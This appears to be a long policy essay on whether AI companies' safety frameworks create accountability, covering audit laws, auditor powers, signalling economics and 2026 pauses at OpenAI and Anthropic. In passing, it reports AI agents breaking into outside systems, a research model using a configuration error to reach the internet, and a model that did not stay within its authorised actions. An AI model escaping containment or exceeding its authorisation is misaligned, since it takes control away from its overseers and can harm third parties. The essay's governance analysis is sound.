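A board can overrule management, but its members meet less often and get much of their information from the managers they supervise, so it helps if evaluators can speak to them without an executive present. Charnock and colleagues suggest OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as suitable bodies. The Trust has some influence through its power over the board, but it can't itself order Anthropic to withdraw a model.

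Of the three, only a government agency can impose a penalty from outside, if the law authorizes it to. But employees may say less to an evaluator who can report them to the state, and a company may be more reluctant to give such an evaluator access.

Charnock and colleagues recommend using all three. The senior employee would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. As the practice matures, particularly serious concerns would go to the government if everything else failed. This seems sensible for most problems, provided each stage has a deadline. Without one, a company could keep a finding at the first stage until it had released the model. If a model were about to cause serious harm, evaluators should be able to go straight to the government.

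The paper also recommends that the developer publish a follow-up report saying which recommendations it will adopt and how, and later report on its progress. SB 315 requires a developer to publish the auditor's findings but not to respond to them, so it could ignore every recommendation until the next auditor repeated it. AB 1405 requires the auditor to suggest remedies but does not require the company to adopt any. Of the rules already in force, the EU's come closest to compelling a response, because the Commission can demand information from a developer and fine it for a misleading answer. But an evaluator's adverse finding does not oblige the Commission to make that demand.

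In Illinois, an adverse finding could still lead to a lawsuit, because a company that fails to comply with its framework has broken the law. The auditor's report might give the Attorney General most of the evidence. The possibility of a lawsuit makes the finding more powerful than anything METR has published, but it also gives the developer a reason to argue with the auditor about whether a deviation was "material" enough to include in the report.

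### Bank examiners and financial auditors

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but the examiners have much more power. Examiners of US national banks work for the government, can look into all of a bank's affairs and can question its officers under oath. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove executives. The public sees very little of what examiners find, so they rely on these official powers rather than on publicity, which METR has to rely on.

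Financial auditors are a closer comparison for SB 315 because they are private firms paid by the companies they audit. They can't order a company to do anything, but they can cause it serious trouble by refusing to approve its accounts. A listed company needs audited accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept accounts that the auditor has declared misleading.

American law also requires financial auditors to report probable lawbreaking they find at listed companies. The auditor must first tell management and make sure that the board's audit committee knows. It must then report to the full board if the matter is material, the company hasn't dealt with it adequately, and the auditor expects that failure to affect its audit opinion or make it resign. The board has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the board doesn't, the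 auditor must send its report to the SEC, whether or not it resigns.

An auditor under SB 315 has neither of these powers. A developer meets the audit requirement even if the report is damning, and can keep releasing models. Illinois could make its audits much stronger by copying the rule for financial auditors, so that the Attorney General received an unredacted report of any serious problem within days.

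### Standards and people

SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants already have standards with that name, which cover matters such as how to plan an audit and document the evidence, but not how to establish that an AI company's monitors would catch a model sabotaging its successor. Unlike SB 315, California's AB 1405 allows for gaps in the standards. It calls for auditors to follow recognised industry standards to the extent that suitable ones are available.

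The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed blueprint for federal rules, including third-party audits, rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". This objection is strong against a law that requires auditors to certify that a model is safe, but weaker against SB 315, because the developer's own framework supplies much of the standard. For example, an auditor needs no new methods to check whether a developer ran a test that it promised to run before release.

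The shortage of auditors is also less severe for compliance work. If ten companies each needed six auditors for three months a year, the work would take 15 full-time people. That would be more than half of METR's technical staff, but a tiny share of a large accounting firm's staff. Accountants could check dates, approvals and records, and hire a few technical experts to examine the tests. SB 315 explicitly allows auditors to contract with such experts.

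Few people can judge whether a framework is adequate, and the developers want to hire many of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations with different skills work together, such as a biosecurity team and specialists in monitoring. They also propose an accreditation programme with several levels and separate endorsements for each specialty, so that a company could tell when an auditor was qualified to examine its security but not its biological tests.

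They also want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed American companies. This nonprofit would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. California's registry is a weaker version. The agency may investigate complaints but has no duty to inspect audits routinely, and a complaint is unlikely when the only people who know an audit was lenient are pleased with the result. The registry has no equivalent of the back-checks in Gujarat.

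California's agency must also convene working groups on standards that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Its criteria for verifiers are due by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audits begin, and its registry can open a year later. The first auditors in Illinois will probably have to write much of their own method, and later auditors may well copy it.

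## Whether frameworks create accountability or mainly serve reputation

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, no American law requires a large developer to hire an outsider to check whether it follows its framework. People who study them disagree about how much the frameworks change what developers do in the meantime.

### The two positions

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, made one of the fullest cases for frameworks in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. Karnofsky argued that people can agree on such a promise even if they disagree about when these models will arrive, and that companies can start long before legislatures do. He expected companies to learn which rules work, so that governments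 could then make the good ones compulsory. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he isn't a neutral advocate, but lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later borrowed from the frameworks.

Publication also lets critics quote a company's words against it, as the Midas Project did in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Critics can use disclosures outside the frameworks in the same way. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar used the company's account of its summer incidents to point out that the earliest had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic had begun its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

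Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public grading, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. Anthropic gives an internal reason for publishing its safety goals: people in many departments have to work together to meet them.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were on OpenAI's board when it briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. A framework might even do harm. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a public commitment "can give the illusion that the company is taking significant action" when it has changed nothing. Legislators who think the companies are already handling the problem may delay regulation.

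California's law, SB 53, took effect about 27 months after Anthropic published the first framework, which is certainly slower than METR wanted. But without the frameworks there might have been no law, since SB 53 largely requires what the biggest companies were already doing, and the governor vetoed the stricter bill that came before it. The sceptics' objection to the law's content is stronger, because any vagueness in a company's framework carries over into what the law requires of that company.

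### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can enforce it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing, but that it becomes less precise as their interests diverge. Nearly every AI developer wants the public to think it is careful, whether or not it is, so the public learns little when a developer says it is careful.

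An action can be more informative. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, an employer can infer something about a person's ability from a diploma because less able people find it harder to get one. If it were equally hard for everyone, it would be just as attractive to less able people, and the employer couldn't use it to tell the two groups apart.

Suppose delaying a model would cost each of two developers $500 million in lost sales, and a reputation for caution is worth $300 million to each. One cares about safety and values the reduced risk at $400 million, which leaves a net cost of $100 million. The reputation is worth more than that, so it delays. The other doesn't care about safety, would lose $200 million overall by delaying, and releases the model. Observers can then tell which developer cares about safety by which one delayed.

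This fails in two cases. If a reputation for caution becomes worth $600 million, perhaps because the company is about to sell shares, both developers delay and the public can't tell which one cares. If nobody can see whether a developer delayed, the careless one can claim that it did and keep its sales.

Even the careful developer in this example wouldn't delay without the reputational reward. A framework can therefore serve a company's reputation and also hold the company to its word, provided that outsiders can tell which companies kept their promises. It helps if it makes breaking a promise worse for the company than never having made it.

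The two positions predict different behaviour when compliance becomes burdensome. If frameworks create accountability, developers would mostly comply, face noticeable consequences when they don't, and make sacrifices when a model reaches a written threshold. If frameworks mainly serve reputation, developers would keep promises that are easy and visible but neglect those that are difficult and hidden. They would also reword or reinterpret a clause shortly before it constrained them, and make sacrifices after scandals.

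Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause and OpenAI's late clarification of the clause that applied to GPT-5.3-Codex both fit the second set of predictions, but the rest of the record is more mixed.

### The White House commitments

The best systematic study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises examines promises that predate the frameworks. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models, protect model weights, reward people who reported flaws, and publish what the models could do. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

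Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They scored all 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 judgements. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had had only five months. The six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

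Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% across three indicators. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon scored any points.

This is what we would expect if frameworks mainly serve reputation, because good security is expensive and customers can't see it. But a company also has a legitimate reason not to publish details of its defences, since they could help thieves. Some of the zeros also mean little, because several of these companies mostly use other people's models and Meta was giving its weights away. Wang and colleagues accept that some of the commitments didn't suit every company that signed them.

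The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be more or less than what they did. Some of the promises, such as advancing privacy, were also very easy to keep. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any on the market at the time, so a company well behind the leaders could argue that it had promised nothing about its current products.

The study can't show that the commitments changed anything, because a company with a high score might have done the same without signing. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did about it and whether they would have done the same anyway. Anthropic has a page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026. A list of good practices is useful, but it doesn't show what the commitments changed unless the company says which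 practices it adopted because of them.

### Late and missing documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and the card would come when the model was generally available, but by the end of March anyone could use the model for free. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outsiders, including the British government's institute, had tested the model.

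OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025, because it didn't consider the model frontier. That was reasonable on grounds of risk, since OpenAI already had more capable models. But a promise that covers only "frontier" or "generally available" models leaves the company to decide when it applies.

Elon Musk's xAI was slower. It published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the deadline it had accepted at Seoul, but the draft applied only to future models that it wasn't yet developing. The company said it would issue a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May, and its critics could find no public explanation. It published the finished framework on 20 August. In July, it released Grok 4 without a system card. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, replied to critics that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.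 xAI published a model card six weeks after the release.

These lapses don't fit either position very well. A model card takes little work to produce and everyone can see when it is missing, so a company that cared only about its reputation should have published on time. Most likely, the companies were in a hurry and expected little trouble. They were right about that, since none of them paid a fine or seems to have lost many customers. A large developer that did the same today would be breaking California law, which supports Karnofsky's argument that voluntary practice can grow into regulation.

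Anthropic disclosed a more serious problem in its August risk report, though most of the press coverage led with something else. Its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains. Supporters of frameworks can rightly say that the duty to publish regular reports brought out this embarrassing fact, but sceptics are also right that a central safeguard had a gap for eleven months and nobody outside the company noticed.

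### The costly decisions of 2026

Late paperwork is weak evidence of what a developer will do when compliance would set its work back by months. OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions in 2026 with much more at stake.

| Decision | Did a clause require it? | What else could explain it? | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, August | Yes, at least in part | The attack on Hugging Face | Only through OpenAI's account |
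| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks and its largest run for longer | Partly | The same attack | Only through OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities at release, September | Yes | Fear of liability or bad publicity | Largely, by testing the public model |
| OpenAI pauses training for 11 days, September | It cited none | An agent reached the internet | Partly |
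| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Possibly | Two months of bad publicity | Only that the model never appeared |
| Anthropic pauses some evaluations and training, August | Probably not | Break-ins by its own models | Only through Anthropic's account |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November | Probably not | Its listing, and calls to slow down | METR's embedded staff perhaps could |

### OpenAI and Astra

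OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that the then-unreleased Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

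OpenAI's decision to slow the release of its Astra model is the best evidence that a framework can affect a costly decision. OpenAI had written down the cyber risk threshold long before, and it slowed the release within a day or so after its own tests suggested that Astra might have reached it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so that incident alone doesn't explain why OpenAI singled it out. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own model could do. Anthropic has a competing claim, since it had held back its Mythos model for months.

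It is less clear that OpenAI did everything its framework required. The April 2025 edition called for OpenAI to halt further development of a model at this level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new controls. That would comply if those controls were what the framework required and OpenAI had specified them by 7 August, but outsiders can't tell how complete they were. OpenAI could also argue that the clause didn't apply until it confirmed the model's level on 1 September.

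OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the wider pause, which stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold. The company's later *Path to Astra* (2026) ties the two-week pause more closely to the attack and says that OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

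OpenAI also wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which suggests that it was doing things the framework did not require. For example, it had started monitoring much more of its models' activity, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. An evaluator with access to the logs could easily check whether they did. This promise is more definite than most of those in the frameworks, but OpenAI made it in a blog post.

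ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes Altman explaining the pause by saying "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety. Public promises are supposed to guide decisions in this way, but he might have used the same words to make a decision forced on him by the attack look principled. The article also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied.

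In a single announcement on 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It began a limited release two days later, 27 days after its first warning. Nobody outside the company knows when it had originally planned to release the model, so the length of the delay is unknown.

The limits on the released model are easier to verify than the pauses. OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. It also said the model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with an account can try to get past those refusals, although a few successes wouldn't disprove the overall percentage.

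### The September pause and the cancelled release

On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The escape is enough to explain the pause, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have cited a clause of its framework.

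Some evidence of what OpenAI did during the pause is public. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its own models to look for ways out of its test environments. The models found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's maintainers have since issued updated versions and a public record of the flaw. Outsiders can therefore confirm that OpenAI did at least some serious security work, but not that it had stopped training at the time.

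According to Reuters, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had said earlier that month that a model with Critical hacking abilities needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions as well as malicious users. If GPT-6.1 was at that level, which seems likely for a successor to Astra, the framework may well have prevented its release.

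But OpenAI had other good reasons not to release a model that exceeded its instructions, especially two months after its agents had attacked another company. A company with no framework might have made the same choice. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it went without one product for a while but kept competing. Cancelling the release was probably still expensive, and OpenAI could have kept the test results private, so I find it hard to dismiss the decision as publicity.

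### Anthropic's pauses

After disclosing its models' break-ins on 30 July, Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the pause to these incidents. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails.

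Anthropic's policy is unlikely to have caused this pause. The company had removed cyber operations from the policy in February, and for misaligned models it had promised mainly to describe the risk. Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and a threshold can't trigger a response if the tests miss the problem. Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

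The November delay is harder to explain. No incident prompted it, according to the passage of Amodei's essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its 26 October filing. That was about two weeks before the company declared its automated research threshold crossed, so the declaration itself didn't trigger the decision. Anthropic may still have seen the threshold coming and acted early, which would count in the policy's favour.

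Tech Trenches makes the best case for doubting the delay. Anthropic alone knows when it had planned to start training and decides when its security is good enough to begin. Meanwhile it kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

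The shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, or roughly $90 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. If even a small part of the rise came from the essay, a company that cared nothing about safety might have found the delay worthwhile, as in the example where reputation is worth $600 million. However, Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise the essay caused. Amodei also couldn't have counted on the rise.

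Other parts of the announcement appear to require more sacrifice. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that moving researchers from capabilities to safety is a real sacrifice too. Such a move is also harder to fake than a date on a private calendar, because the researchers know whether they have moved.

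Tech Trenches goes too far in saying that nobody else can check the delay, because METR's six employees inside Anthropic could probably find out whether the training run had started, though they don't appear to have reported on it. The delay isn't over, and Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He also said that smaller internal research was continuing, and argued that only a law could make every company comply.

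Holding back Mythos from February to June may have set Anthropic back more than any of this. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Anthropic was worried largely about the model's skill at hacking, a danger that its policy no longer named for most of that time, so the decision had little to do with the written policy.

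### Why the record cannot settle the cause

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their agents had attacked outside systems, and both paused some of their training within weeks. OpenAI's framework had a cybersecurity threshold, while Anthropic's main policy no longer covered cybersecurity. This rough comparison suggests that the incidents were enough to make a developer pause without a clause requiring it. OpenAI's framework explains the company's extra restrictions on Astra, a model that had attacked nobody, better than it explains the rest of the company's response.

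Two companies are too few to prove this, and they differ in other ways. OpenAI's incident was larger and brought more pressure from the press and governments. Anthropic also had some rules on cyberattacks, because the European Code covers them.

Frameworks were also weakest on loss of control, the danger that caused most of these pauses. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against it were badly underdeveloped across the industry, and that most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they hadn't already identified. Few detailed clauses existed, so few of the summer's decisions could have followed one. This suggests that the frameworks are incomplete, but it doesn't show that a company would ignore a good clause.

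The bigger difficulty is that most of the evidence comes from the companies. A developer has more reason to announce a pause than to announce that it considered one and went ahead. It can also attribute a decision to its framework or to its own initiative, depending on which makes it look better. Lapses become public only if the company discloses them, someone leaks them, or a victim reports them. The number of known pauses and lapses is therefore weak evidence of how often developers comply.

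Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done about Astra without a Preparedness Framework. Researchers studying other industries can sometimes get around this problem by comparing companies that joined a voluntary scheme with companies that didn't. Andrew King and Michael Lenox did so in 2000 for Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety programme, and found that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members.

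That is a discouraging precedent for voluntary promises without penalties, but the study was possible only because federal law made chemical plants report their toxic emissions, whether or not they had joined. No comparable figure exists for every AI developer. Nearly all the leading American developers have also published frameworks, which leaves few similar companies without one to compare them with.

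Companies may have better evidence about individual decisions in their internal records. An embedded evaluator could read the messages of the staff who paused Astra and check whether they cited the framework, whether somebody proposed going ahead and lost the argument because of it, or whether nobody mentioned it until the press office wrote the announcement. Such records wouldn't prove what the company would have done without the framework, since people can cite a rule to justify what they already wanted, but they would reveal much more than another public promise.
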